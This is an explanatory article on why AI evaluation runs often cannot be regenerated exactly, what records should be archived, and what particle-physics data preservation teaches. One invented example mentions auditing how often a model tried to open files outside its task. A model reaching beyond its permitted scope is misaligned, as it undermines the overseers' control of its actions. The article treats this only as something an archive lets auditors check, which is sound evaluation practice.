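# Archiving and provenance of AI evaluation runs that cannot be exactly reproduced

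## What an evaluation run is, and three ways of repeating it

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do, or what it tends to do when given a task. Developers use evaluations to decide whether a model is safe to release, governments use them to check on developers, and researchers use them to compare systems. The result is usually published as a number, such as the percentage of tasks passed. That number comes from an *evaluation run*, which is one execution of the test from the first input to the final score.

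Readers of a scientific result usually assume that someone who doubts it could repeat the work. With AI evaluations this is often impossible, because the provider has withdrawn the model or because the same model gives different answers to the same question. The stored record of the run is then the only evidence for the score. Whether anyone should believe the result therefore depends on what the record contains, how long it is kept, and whether it can be shown to be unaltered.

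### One evaluation from task to score

*OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models serve as personal assistants. This benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with rules for scoring them) has all the usual parts of an *agent* evaluation, which tests a model that acts by calling software tools. It contains eight simulated lives, each sixty days long, with 24 problems hidden in each. In one problem, an insurer lists a premium as unpaid although a bank receipt shows the payment. The agent gets no list of problems, so it has to notice the contradiction itself, consult both parties once it has permission, and take a protective step by day 37.

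A program called the *harness* runs the test. Each simulated morning, it opens a new conversation and sends the model the day's events, a list of available records and the notes saved on earlier days. The model replies with a call to one of twelve tools, for example to compare two records or contact someone. The harness passes the call to the *environment*, here a simulator that holds the current state of the simulated life, and returns the result to the model. The model then produces its next step. The *transcript* is the ordered record of one agent's inputs, reasoning, tool calls, tool results and outputs.

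A *scorer*, which may be a program, a model or a person, turns the transcript into a score. Zhang and colleagues used all three. Two language models read each transcript without knowing which system had produced it, software checked the timing of actions and the simulator's receipts, and human reviewers checked every transcript. Each problem received six yes-or-no marks, from "opened a relevant source" to "the user's option survived". The headline score uses only the last mark. If Y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the score over K attempts at a problem is (Y₁ + … + Y_K) / K. Each of the six systems went through each of the eight lives three times, which gave 144 transcripts and 3,456 scored attempts.

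A *model snapshot* is one fixed set of weights, the numbers produced by training. Outside evaluators seldom have the snapshot of a commercial model. Instead, they send requests to an *endpoint*, a network address where a provider serves a model under a given name. The provider may later serve different weights under the same name. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues accessed the model Qwen3-Max through a routing service. They fixed the sampling settings and matched the random seeds across conditions, but still warned that the responses could vary on the provider's side. Rahman (2026), in *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, reported 720 calls to a hosted model and similarly cautioned that the same model identifier may later produce different outputs.

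Changing the harness can move a score as much as changing the model does. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) describes a case in which identical weights of LLaMA-65B scored 63.7 on a well-known set of exam questions under one harness and 48.8 under another. The two harnesses phrased the prompts and extracted the answers differently. A score therefore depends on the snapshot, harness, environment and scorer together, and a record that names only the model omits most of what produced the score.

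### Exact regeneration, re-analysis and re-run

Someone who doubts a score may ask to see it repeated and mean any of three things.

*Exact regeneration* means running the evaluation again and getting the same outputs, token for token (tokens are the word fragments in which language models read and write). Success would be strong evidence that the record is genuine and that it lists enough of the inputs and settings to reproduce the run. It would not show that the score is right. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) notes in a footnote that if the source code contains a mistake, a second researcher who runs the same code will get a consistent but incorrect result. Success also would not show that the behaviour was typical, because the regenerated transcript is the same single sample.

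Parts of a run may be exactly reproducible even when the whole run is not. Zhang and colleagues archived their simulator together with every action the agents took. They report that replaying the actions passed its checks for all 144 transcripts without any new model calls. The environment's responses can therefore be regenerated, while the model's outputs are available only as saved records.

*Re-analysis* means recomputing scores or conclusions from the stored record without running the tested model. It can show whether the published number follows from the transcripts, and whether another defensible scoring rule would have given a different one. Masters and colleagues applied different scoring rules to unchanged outputs, and scores moved by up to 20.9 percentage points. But re-analysis can use only what was recorded. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know how often a failing agent still had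 the necessary facts in its last input before the deadline. For five of their six systems, they could answer this only for the second and third runs, because they had not archived the complete requests from the first.

A less complete record limits what others can re-analyze. Rahman left the raw prompts and responses out of the public package and so claimed only "analysis-level reproducibility". Outsiders can recompute the tables from the coded fields but cannot check whether those fields fairly describe what the model wrote.

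Someone re-analysing archived results can also make new model calls without noticing. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) comes with a command that recomputes the whole analysis from archived episodes, opens no network connection, and stops if it finds an API key (the password for a model provider's service) on the machine. This prevents anyone from mistaking new model calls for an analysis of the old ones. The distinction is less clear when the scorer is itself a language model, because scoring the old transcripts again means running the scorer again, and its verdicts may vary too. *Transect* (2026), on analysing long agent transcripts, recommends keeping the source transcripts, the selected sample, the judging settings and the stored results of each analysis together. An investigator can then tell a change in the evidence from a change in the processing.

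A *re-run* means carrying out the same procedure again and comparing the results statistically. Of the three ways of repeating a run, it is the one that tests whether a finding holds beyond the recorded runs. It also shows how unreliable a single score can be. Over three runs of *OptionWorld*, the system Astra solved 61.6% of the problems on average, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points between runs, while DeepSeek averaged 48.3% with a standard deviation of 13.0 points. A second team that got 38% for DeepSeek would therefore have little reason to suspect error or misconduct in the original runs.

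A re-run, however, needs the same model rather than a successor. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) argues that when a model serves as a judge, the provider's designated replacement can be useful in operation without being equivalent to the retired model as evidence. The paper claims an independent reprocessing of released files, but explicitly not a fresh run of the 600 hosted-model calls behind them.

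In this invented example, one of the three remains possible after the other two no longer are. Suppose a laboratory gave a model 200 tasks, once each, and published a score of 62%, or 124 passes. It kept the transcripts, the scoring program and the verdicts. A year later, the provider has shut the model down, so exact regeneration and a re-run are both impossible, and testing the successor would measure only the successor. A sceptic can still read the transcripts. She finds that the scorer rejected six correct answers because they ended in a full stop, corrects the rule, applies it to all 200 transcripts and gets 130 passes, or 65%. She can also count how often the model tried to open files outside its task, which nobody thought to count at the time. She cannot learn whether the model would have passed the same tasks on another day, because the record holds only one attempt at each. If the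 laboratory had kept only the 200 verdicts, she could have checked little more than the percentage calculation.

This is close to what happened to Sarkar (2026) in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* Sarkar asked eight open models to read a prompt and list its rules and conditions as structured data, repeated each request several times, and ranked the models by how well each model's answers agreed with one another. Within ten weeks of the measurements, four of the eight endpoints were no longer available, so nobody can run the study again as specified. Sarkar had stored results from the individual runs, including 293 raw outputs, and used them to audit the ranking without new measurements. The last model stayed last in 99% of resampled versions of the table, but the leader kept first place in only 68%. Switching between two equally defensible rules for merging repeated measurements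 changed four of the eight rows and moved the overall figure by 7 percentage points.

Sarkar also could not determine why another model, a version of DeepSeek, had returned nothing usable in 27 logged attempts. He came to suspect the time limit in the study's own software, but the log did not contain enough information to confirm this, and the provider had since retired the model.

### Reproducibility and replicability

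Scientists have established terms for some of this. The National Academies define reproducibility as obtaining "consistent results using the same input data", along with the same methods, code and conditions of analysis. Replicability means obtaining consistent results across studies that address the same question, each with its own data. The committee chose the word "consistent" deliberately. It thought it reasonable to expect bit-for-bit identical output from most computations, but accepted that in some settings researchers must settle for agreement within a justified range.

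The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing, awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed. According to ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), a different team *reproduces* a computational result when it uses the original author's artifacts, meaning the digital objects that went into the experiment or came out of it, and *replicates* the result when it develops its own artifacts independently. Repeatability means that researchers can reliably repeat their own computation. These badges have never required exact agreement. The first version of ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* asked for results to agree within a tolerance suited to the type of experiment, closely enough that the paper's main claims still held.

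Until 2020, ACM used "reproduced" and "replicated" the other way round. It swapped them on the advice of a standards organisation, to match usage in the wider scientific community. But a review by Barba (2018), cited by the National Academies, found that some fields use the words interchangeably, while others distinguish them but disagree about which word has which meaning.

Even after the exchange, the two sets of definitions part company over AI evaluations:

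| What someone does | National Academies (2019) | ACM since 2020 | ACM before 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputes the score from the stored transcripts | Reproducibility | Reproducibility | Replicability |
| Runs the original harness on the same model again, as a different team | Replicability, if transcripts count as data | Reproducibility | Replicability |
| Builds a new test of the same question | Replicability | Replicability | Reproducibility |

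The middle row is hard to classify. If the tasks are the data and the transcripts are the results of a computation, a second run reuses the old data, which the National Academies call reproducibility. If the transcripts are data that the evaluator collected, a second run collects new data and is a replication. The National Academies recommend that researchers share, along with the inputs, the output of any step that is nondeterministic and that nobody can reproduce even in principle. They did not have language models in mind, but this recommendation leans towards treating transcripts as data.

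Usage is no more consistent within AI evaluation. Sarkar calls a model reproducible when identical requests return identical structure, which is closer to ACM's repeatability. Readers have to work out what each of these words means was kept fixed and what was done again, whereas "exact regeneration", "re-analysis" and "re-run" indicate this directly.

### Data to keep and data to compute again

How long transcripts should be kept also depends on whether they are collected or computed. The National Science Board's *Long-Lived Digital Data Collections* (2005), a policy report for American research, sorted data by origin for this purpose. Its second chapter, *The Elements of the Digital Data Collections Universe*, distinguishes observational, computational and experimental data and gives different advice on each.

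Observational data record something that cannot be observed again, such as the temperature of the ocean on a certain date, the attitudes of voters before an election, or a supernova. Archives usually keep them indefinitely. Computational data come from running a model or simulation. The Board thought long-term preservation of the output might be unnecessary if comprehensive information about the model survives, including a full description of the hardware, software and input data. The archive should then keep the model and its documentation so that anyone can produce the output again. Experimental data need not, in principle, be kept forever if the experiment can be accurately repeated, but the Board advised keeping them for the long term when some of the conditions are unknown or repeating the experiment would cost too much.

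An evaluator who tests an AI model through an endpoint holds a record of what a certain service returned on a certain day, and in that respect the record resembles the ocean temperature. The evaluation also looks like the computational case, because it consists of software running on computers and leaves behind files that other software could presumably generate again. But the Board permits discarding computational output only on a condition that this evaluator cannot meet. The evaluator has the harness and the tasks, while the provider has the weights, the serving software and the hardware, and may change or withdraw any of them.

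Evaluations can also be seen as experiments, since the evaluator sets the conditions, and for a model still in service that may be the better description. The advice hardly changes, because the Board would also keep experimental data when the conditions are unknown or the cost of repeating the experiment is prohibitive. Unknown conditions are the more general problem. Masters and colleagues cite estimates that the total cost of evaluating the most advanced models has risen between 3- and 18-fold a year, and conclude that agent runs nobody preserved are in practice lost. Other runs are cheap (Zhang and colleagues paid about $31 in model fees for 27 resumed runs of their simulation), but no budget makes it possible to repeat a run once the model has been retired.

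The category can also differ between parts of a run. When an evaluator tests an open-weights model in a simulator on hardware they control, the run is much closer to the Board's computational case, although small numerical differences can still occur. *OptionWorld* has both computational and observational data. Its simulator's replies are computational, because the archived code and recorded actions will reproduce them. The commercial models' replies are observational, and if the only copy is lost, the code cannot reproduce them.

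## Why a run cannot be regenerated exactly

Even an evaluator who owns the hardware and has the model's weights may fail to get the same transcript twice. Commercial models are harder to rerun exactly because the provider shares the server among many customers and may change or withdraw the model. Websites, human participants and model-based scorers are further sources of variation.

### Arithmetic that depends on order

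The most basic cause is the way computers round when they add. Language models commonly run in BF16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits and keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. It can represent 1 and 1.0078125, but nothing in between. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the total of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 depends on the order of addition. If the two small numbers are added first, they make 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which is slightly closer to 1.0078125 than to 1, so the computer rounds up. If 0.0016 and 1 are added first, their sum, 1.0016, rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

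A language model computes its scores for possible next tokens from sums with thousands of terms. A graphics processor (GPU) splits each sum among parallel workers and then adds their partial results. The programs that do this, called *kernels*, often use a split that depends on the amount of work they receive. Servers also process several requests together in a *batch* to make full use of the GPU. Other users' requests can therefore change the batch size, and with it the split and the order of addition. Adding in a different order can change how the results are rounded, which can alter the last digits of the token scores for the evaluator's request.

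Evaluators who want repeatable output usually set the *temperature* to zero. This setting controls how randomly the software picks the next token, and at zero the software always takes the one with the highest probability. This works until two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues recorded where two temperature-zero answers to the same question diverged. In the first answer, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the second, "have" led 46.65% to 46.64%. Each token depends on the ones before it, so from that word on the model was continuing two different texts.

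Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, explain why only close contests are at risk. A model first assigns each token a raw score, or logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. With two candidate tokens, the probability p of the first depends only on the difference d between the logits:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

A small change in a token's log-odds changes its probability p by roughly p(1 − p) times as much. If rounding shifts the log-odds by 0.1, a probability of 50% moves by about 2.5 percentage points, and a probability of 99% by about 0.1. Fu and colleagues ran prompts 50 times on several open models and four types of GPU, in batches of 2 to 16 that included unrelated questions. The logits varied by similar amounts at every probability, but the probabilities themselves varied appreciably only between about 0.1 and 0.9. About 90% of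 the token probabilities they tracked moved by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs, and roughly 1% moved by as much as 5%.

That small share is enough to change a long transcript. Yuan and colleagues gave four open models the same tests at temperature zero in 12 runtime configurations, covering two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. One model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, writes out long reasoning before it answers. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, its BF16 answers diverged between configurations on every problem, after about 46 tokens on average. Across the 12 configurations, accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points, and the length of the answers to a given problem had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. In FP32, a 32-bit format with much finer rounding, neither accuracy nor answer length varied on this test.

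The 9-point figure amounts to only fewer than three problems, because each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's answers diverged on 99.6% of them, but the standard deviation of accuracy was only about 1 point. Numerical noise can therefore make exact regeneration almost impossible even when a re-run on a large test scores close to the original. This may not matter to someone who only wants the average. But if the model did something alarming on one task, a new run will probably go differently, and the stored transcript is the only record of the original run.

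Fixing the random seed is not enough to reproduce a run exactly. Above temperature zero, the software samples tokens at random. A seed can repeat the random draws, but the software applies them to slightly different probabilities each time.

### What stable arithmetic costs

The simplest remedy is to compute in FP32. According to Yuan and colleagues, this doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. They also propose a compromise, LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. It used 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged between configurations.

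A *batch-invariant* kernel instead adds the numbers for each request in the same order, however many other requests share the batch. This makes it slower, because it can no longer choose the fastest split for the current load. According to *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026), the company Thinking Machines Lab reported in 2025 that kernels without this property caused identical temperature-zero requests to get different answers. vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, now has a batch-invariant mode.

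Zhu and Zhang tested that mode on a self-hosted server with an open-weights model that had to rank ten candidate solutions to a problem. They sent the same 100 requests in five passes. With no other traffic, pairs of well-formed replies to the same request disagreed in 1.28% of cases. With eight other streams of requests running, they disagreed in 10.75%. Their preregistered rule, fixed publicly before the measurements, also counted malformed replies as disagreements. Under that rule, agreement fell from 0.928 with no other traffic to 0.830 with the eight streams.

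Batch-invariant kernels should have prevented this effect. The test covered one model on one software stack, and the GPU driver version was not recorded, so the results do not show why batch-invariant mode fell short. They are still a good reason to test a server under realistic load before relying on that mode.

An evaluator also can't simply pick a safe batch size. Fu and colleagues found that variation increased with batch size, whereas Yuan and colleagues found more variation with smaller batches. The two results may be compatible, because Fu and colleagues repeated runs on a single GPU with other prompts alongside, while Yuan and colleagues compared different hardware at each batch size. Until this question is resolved, the record should include the batch size, whatever its value.

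### Shared endpoints

Most evaluators of commercial models do not control the number format, the kernels or the load. Zhu and Zhang measured how this affects repeated requests in more detail than anyone else discussed here. They did so because their original project failed. They had planned to test whether a model could judge from part of a worked solution whether the final answer would be right. They first required the judging model to pass stability checks with thresholds fixed in advance, and it failed them in both campaigns.

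The audited logs cover 52,988 request attempts, of which 52,574 got a response. The two main conclusions are based on much smaller samples, 31 groups of candidate solutions and 100 replayed requests.

In the first campaign, the judge estimated the probability that each of four solutions to an arithmetic problem was correct. When Zhu and Zhang repeated a tenth of the measurements in the same session, the estimates changed little (median 0.0067), but the rankings based on them had a median correlation of only 0.400 with the original rankings, below the required 0.90. The solutions were nearly tied. In 84% of the tasks, all four were right or all four were wrong, and the median smallest gap between two estimates was about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Zhu and Zhang accept that their task design produced these near-ties, so the failure to reach 0.90 is weak evidence about endpoints.

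In the second campaign, a judge ranked ten candidate solutions. At least 24 hours later, Zhu and Zhang sent 100 of the requests again, byte for byte identical, to the same model name. Only 78 of the new replies matched the originals exactly, short of the required 99%. Ordinary software checks would not have caught the difference, because every request had arrived, every reply was well formed, and none of the recorded metadata had changed.

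Comparing complete rankings of ten items is a strict test, because a single swap between neighbours counts as a mismatch. Half of the 22 changed rankings differed by one such swap, and 98.6% of all pairs of candidates kept their order. The top candidate stayed the same in 95 of the 100 replays, so an evaluation that used only the top choice would have found 5% disagreement.

Zhu and Zhang first called the effect "overnight drift", which implied that the provider had changed something between the two days. They then sent the 100 requests in five sessions on each of two days. Median agreement was 0.805 between sessions on the same day and 0.800 between sessions on different days. A second round, over five days, gave 0.815 and 0.810. The extra day made no measurable difference, so an evaluator could have seen the same instability within one afternoon. However, same-day agreement fell to 0.78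 on one of the five days, and the drop could not have been predicted from the metadata.

Changing provider did not make replies reproducible either. Across 4,000 calls to four providers, median same-day agreement was 0.740 for a Mistral model, 0.775 for a Qwen model, 0.850 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 0.879 for a DeepSeek model. Two of the four providers returned no *system fingerprint*, a code that is supposed to identify the configuration behind a reply. OpenAI's fingerprint took 19 different values in one day's test, and replies with the same fingerprint agreed slightly less often (0.854) than replies with different ones (0.884). DeepSeek's fingerprint stayed constant while the replies varied. While preparing, Zhu and Zhang also found a provider that rejected a temperature of zero and accepted only 0.6.

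This evidence comes from a preprint that tested only synthetic arithmetic tasks, with one prompt template. Rankings might be much steadier for candidates that differ more clearly. Zhu and Zhang also cannot say what caused the instability at the providers. Their self-hosted test shows that load can produce noise of this size, but outsiders cannot see the load on a commercial server.

The noise also hides any changes that a provider makes behind an unchanged model name. According to Anthropic documentation cited by Zhu and Zhang, a fixed model identifier always refers to the same weights, but changes in the serving infrastructure can still cause "minor differences in observable behavior". Sarkar, who also requested models by name, could not verify which weights had produced the responses, and notes that an unannounced revision would have looked the same as ordinary nondeterminism.

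An evaluator who replays one request and gets a different answer has therefore learned very little. The useful comparison is between the rate of disagreement now and the rate at the time of the original run, and the second figure exists only if someone measured it then. (Zhu and Zhang also propose a scale for how firmly a study identifies its model snapshot, which belongs with the discussion of provenance.)

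### Retired models

Once a provider retires a model, evaluators can no longer rerun it, as they could if noise were the only problem. Sarkar compared eight models using measurements taken between 30 May and 11 June 2026, and the provider withdrew four of them on 15 July. By 17 August, requests for those four returned an error message with the retirement date. Ten of the fifteen models named in the study, including some used only for trials, were gone by then.

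The withdrawals also limit which of Sarkar's conclusions anyone can still improve. In the resampled tables, only the bottom of the ranking was secure, and the model in last place is still in service. The middle four models kept their places in 27% to 48% of the samples, and the order of the top two was also uncertain. The leader's score was based on three prompts and the runner-up's on 22, so more measurements might well have settled which was better, but both models are among the four withdrawn.

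Sarkar's original prompts contained explicit markers for the rules that the models had to list. In a follow-up, Sarkar gave real prompts without such markers to eleven models then in service, to see whether the models would rank in the same order. This comparison was also limited, because only four models appeared in both experiments. Their order was broadly similar (rank correlation 0.80), but with four models this could easily be chance (p = 0.20).

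The saved outputs did allow one check that didn't require the models to still be available. Sarkar compared the outputs with the markers in the original prompts and found that the models had recovered 86% of the marked items on average. Consistency was a poor guide to accuracy. The larger of two Mistral models was slightly more consistent than the smaller one but recovered fewer of the marked items.

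These were open models, so anyone with the weights could still host them. That would test the same models under different serving software, but it would not establish how the original service behaved. Outsiders cannot do even this with a closed commercial model.

*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 articles with language-model experiments from two 2024 software engineering conferences. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models. Eighteen of the 69 came with code and data that looked complete, but only five of those were complete enough to run. The team re-ran the experiments from these five up to 30 times each, with a spending limit of $500 per study. They reproduced two of the five in part and could not reproduce the other three at all.

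The team reports in its text that withdrawn models affected at least four of the 18 studies, but its table lists five. Six studies had incomplete files, and six had problems with the versions of their software libraries. Researchers can sometimes rewrite missing files and find old libraries, but the team could do nothing about a withdrawn model. The team could not reproduce most of a study by Ahmed and colleagues on summarising program code, because that part had used OpenAI's withdrawn code-davinci-002.

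Imprecise model names caused similar problems. Ten of the 18 sets of code did not specify the dated version of the model. Pan and colleagues had reported that GPT-4 translated programs from Python into other languages with an average success rate of 79.9%. Angermeir and colleagues had to guess which version was used. They chose one from June 2023, and the central 95% of their estimates ran from 45.6% to 55.3%. The run-to-run variation they observed is far too small to explain the difference. But they had also rebuilt part of the software environment, and without knowing the original version, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the model.

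Other results held up better. In a study by Xiao and colleagues on extracting structure from computer logs, 25 of 32 reported values fell within the range of the new runs, and the others came close. However, the team that did the new runs used a criterion that was lenient where results were noisy. They counted an original value as likely to be reproducible if it lay within the central 95% range estimated from their own runs. In a study on finding security flaws, one configuration's precision ranged from 50% to 82% over 30 runs, so very different original values would have passed.

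### Websites and search results

When an agent works on the live internet, people who do not know about the experiment change its conditions by editing pages, deleting them and changing how search engines rank them. An agent that can post or buy things may also alter the site, in which case the next run starts from a different state.

Small differences in the model's output make a run even harder to regenerate exactly, because the agent's next search depends on what it has just written. Once one search query differs, the model receives different pages and continues from those. If a run contains 30 model calls and each independently has a 98% chance of coming out the same, the chance that all 30 do is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%.

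The problem is clearest in tests of forecasting ability. If a test asks whether a law will pass by June, a model run in July can look up the answer that a model run in May had to predict. Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026) point out in *OracleProto* that changing web pages and search results make it hard to attribute a difference between two rounds of such a test to the models. Telling a model to ignore events after a certain date is unreliable, and a search engine's date filter may return an old page to which newer information has been added.

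Ma and colleagues tried to make past questions usable again by controlling what the model can find. Their search tool requests only material up to the day before the outcome became known, and the tested model cannot change that date. A second model checks each search result and removes any that contain later information. It is given the result and the cutoff date, but not the question or the answer. The team ran 27 model configurations on 300 questions, three times each, for 24,300 predictions. An audit found that 1.37% of the search results still contained later information after both steps.

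This method keeps later information out of the test, but it cannot restore the web as it was during the first run. The search index may have lost a page since then or may now rank others above it. A stored collection of pages would return the same material every time, but Ma and colleagues note that such collections differ from the open web in what they cover and how they change. An agent may also request a page that nobody saved. Even with a good collection, only the original transcript shows which pages the first agent received.

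### Human participants

An evaluation with human participants cannot be repeated exactly, whatever the technical settings. Suppose that an evaluation measures whether a model can talk people out of an opinion. The original participants cannot repeat it under the same conditions, because they remember the conversation and may have changed their minds. New participants bring other opinions, and public opinion may have shifted in the meantime. Even if the model were deterministic, one differently worded question from a participant would lead to a different reply, and the rest of the conversation would differ as well.

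An evaluator can do a re-run by recruiting new participants under the same rules and comparing the averages, as psychology researchers do. This may be very good evidence about the general effect, but it cannot recover what a particular person said to the model or why that person gave in. Human scorers pose a milder version of this problem. They can read the same transcript twice, but they may apply a rule differently a year later, or remember their first verdict and repeat it.

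### Scorers that change

A model-based scorer can give different verdicts on the same text. In Zhu and Zhang's replay test, which reran only the judge on fixed candidate solutions, agreement was 0.78. This variation affects re-analysis as well as new runs, so an archive may hold every word the tested model produced and still not reproduce the published ranking.

Besides noise, the form of the question affects the judge's results. In an early version of Zhu and Zhang's protocol, the judge answered with the letter A or B, one of which meant "correct". Swapping the meanings of the letters tended to reverse the ranking of the solutions, with a median correlation of −0.632. Someone who reconstructs a scoring prompt from a published description could get such a detail wrong without noticing.

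Combining several verdicts reduces the noise. Zhu and Zhang simulated this using the variation they had measured at one endpoint. Two combined rankings agreed exactly in 94% of cases when each drew on three calls, 98% with five and 99.9% with nine. But repetition cannot separate candidates that are really tied. In another simulation, based on the nearly tied solutions of the first campaign, none of the 500 trials reached the required stability, even when the number of samples was raised to 500 per measurement, equivalent to 748,000 calls. About a third of the groups contained exact ties.

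Combining verdicts also requires that the judge still be available. Providers revise and retire judges like any other model, and the paper on disappearing evaluators argued that the designated successor may not be equivalent as evidence. The old and new verdicts then come from different judges, and comparing them requires running both judges on the same transcripts while both are in service.

Some evaluations don't need a model as scorer. Ma and colleagues had the tested models choose from a list of possible answers, and a program compared the choice with the known outcome. The program always gives the same choice the same score. This method works only for tasks whose possible answers can be listed, which excludes most questions about how an agent behaved during the task.

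How much an evaluator can do about each cause depends largely on who controls the part that varies:

| Cause | What the evaluator can do | Price | What only a record can supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arithmetic on the evaluator's own hardware | Remove most of it with FP32 or batch-invariant kernels, tested under load | About twice the memory and time for FP32; slower kernels and perhaps a server without other traffic | The original text wherever answers still diverge |
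| Noise and silent changes at a shared endpoint | Average over repeated calls, but not remove the cause | Several times as many calls | The individual replies, and how much they varied at the time |
| Retirement of the model | Avoid it by keeping and hosting open weights | Storage and hardware; no closed models | Everything a closed model did |
| Live websites and search indexes | Use a stored copy; filter by date as a partial remedy | Narrower coverage and less realism | The pages and search results that the agent received |
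| Human participants | Recruit a comparable new sample, but not repeat the old one | The cost of a new study | What each participant said and did |
| Model-based scorers | Use a program as scorer, or host an open-weights judge | Only tasks with answers a program can check, or the cost of hosting | The original verdicts and the exact scoring prompt |

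## How other sciences keep experiments they cannot repeat

Other fields faced this problem earlier. Collider experiments cannot be repeated once the collider closes and its tunnel is used for a new machine, and nuclear tests in the atmosphere cannot be repeated once a treaty ends them. Nobody wants to repeat a drug company's animal study just to check its records. People in each field had to decide what to keep, and enough time has passed to judge their decisions.

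### Particle physics: four levels of preservation

Particle physicists were late to take up data preservation. According to *A Validation Framework for the Long Term Preservation of High Energy Physics* (2013), the data from most older experiments "have simply been lost". An international study group, DPHEP (Data Preservation in High Energy Physics), formed at the end of 2008, when several large colliders were closing.

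The group first had to decide what counted as data. In *Data Preservation in High Energy Physics*, Basaglia, Bellis and colleagues (2023) count everything that researchers use to obtain a new result, including measurements, software, manuals, logbooks, minutes of meetings and even address books. Physicists had already learned from earlier attempts that conserving tapes is not enough to preserve data (*DPHEP*, 2013).

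A detector records electrical signals from the particles produced by a collision. *Reconstruction* software turns the signals into tracks and energies, and analysis software turns those into physical results. Simulation software generates artificial collisions and passes them through a model of the detector, so that physicists can estimate what the real detector probably missed. DPHEP's four levels follow this chain, and each level includes the ones before it. The last column below extends the scheme to AI evaluation, which DPHEP did not consider.

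| Level | What physicists keep | What they can do with it | Nearest equivalent in AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Extra documentation, such as the exact values behind a plot | Understand and reuse the published result | A full description of the test and its scores |
| 2 | Data in a simplified format | Teaching and simple analyses | A table of verdicts for each task |
| 3 | Analysis-level data and the software that reads them | A full analysis based on the existing reconstruction | Complete transcripts and the scoring code |
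| 4 | Raw data, with reconstruction and simulation software | Anything the data still allow | All of this plus the harness, environment and model snapshot |

Someone who evaluates a closed model can reach level 3 at best. *OptionWorld* is slightly above level 3 because its simulator still runs, although its commercial models may not. Rahman's public package omitted the raw prompts and responses, so it is close to level 2, which Basaglia and colleagues consider typically insufficient for a new analysis.

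A later search of data from ALEPH, a detector at the LEP collider, shows what level 4 adds. LEP closed in 2000. Ten years later, physicists used ALEPH's data to look for a Higgs boson that decays into four tau particles, which nobody had done while the collaboration was active. They did not find it, but they set limits on how often it occurs. According to the *Status Report of the DPHEP Study Group* (2012), they had to simulate and reconstruct new events for this search, so the old results and simulations would not have been enough.

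Basaglia and colleagues estimate that a dedicated preservation project takes around ten person-years of work, compared with a few thousand for the experiment itself, and leads to about 10% more publications. The BABAR experiment in California published 471 papers before 2012 and 154 afterwards, and two experiments at the HERA collider in Hamburg published 436 before and 62 afterwards. These figures probably overstate the return on preservation work. The people who compiled them run such projects, nobody knows how many of the later papers would have appeared anyway, and volunteers do most of the long-term work, which isn't counted in the budget.

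### The revival of JADE

JADE was a detector at PETRA, a collider at the DESY laboratory in Hamburg. It took data from 1979 to 1986. Its members published their last regular results in 1991 and had no plan for the data after that. *The JADE Experiment at the PETRA e+e- collider* (2022) describes in detail how nearly everything disappeared.

The data, about one terabyte, filled some 6,500 tapes. When DESY needed space for its next collider, it had the tapes packed into 23 aluminium boxes that only a fork-lift could move, stored them in a hall and deleted them from the general catalogue. By 1995 DESY also needed the hall and asked the experiment teams to discard their data or store it elsewhere. A year later it decided to phase out the mainframe computer that could read the tapes.

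A few former members, including Jan Olsson, copied what they could. They kept the reconstructed events and some special selections but gave up the raw data, about 600 gigabytes. Bethke (2010), in *Data Preservation in High Energy Physics*, wrote that the raw data had been copied too, but the 600 new cartridges could hold only about 480 gigabytes, which better fits the later account that the raw data were not copied.

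Reading the old files was harder than copying them. JADE had used an early version of a data format, and DESY no longer had the source code for that version, although someone had once marked it for permanent keeping. The team eventually found a copy elsewhere, but it would not compile on the mainframe. After solving that problem, they discovered that the luminosity files were missing. These files gave a measure of how many collisions to expect in each period, which physicists need to convert a count of events into a rate that other experiments can use.

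A worldwide search among the members produced nothing. Then Olsson found a printout at DESY, on green recycled paper and too faint to scan. The team typed in the numbers by hand, and a checksum routine that had survived with the software caught five typing errors. The team never found the program that simulated the muon detector.

The software was running again by 1999, at first only on one family of IBM machines that stored bytes in the same order as the old mainframe. Starting in 2015, Andrii Verbytskyi and a small group in Munich moved it to Linux. In 2022 the members agreed to make everything public. The data now fit on a memory stick that costs less than 20 euros.

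The main scientific benefit concerned the strong force, which binds quarks together. The strength of this force is a number called the strong coupling, α_s. Quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force, predicts that α_s falls as collision energy rises. JADE had measured collisions at energies between 14 and 44 GeV, a range where the predicted change is large and which no later collider has covered. According to Bethke, physicists in PETRA's time could give α_s at 35 GeV only as 0.14 ± 0.02, an uncertainty of 14% that came mostly from theory.

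A re-analysis published in 2009 applied much better calculations to the old events and found α_s = 0.1172 at the standard reference energy of 91 GeV, with a combined uncertainty of about 0.005, or 4%. The JADE results alone excluded a constant coupling at 99% confidence. Some of the most useful data were those taken at 14 and 22 GeV, which physicists had hardly used in the 1980s because no simulation described them well. Newer simulations, tuned on LEP data at much higher energies, described them without adjustment.

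The *Status Report of the DPHEP Study Group* credits the rescue to "huge individual commitment and some elements of good luck", and this reliance on chance weakens the case for preservation.

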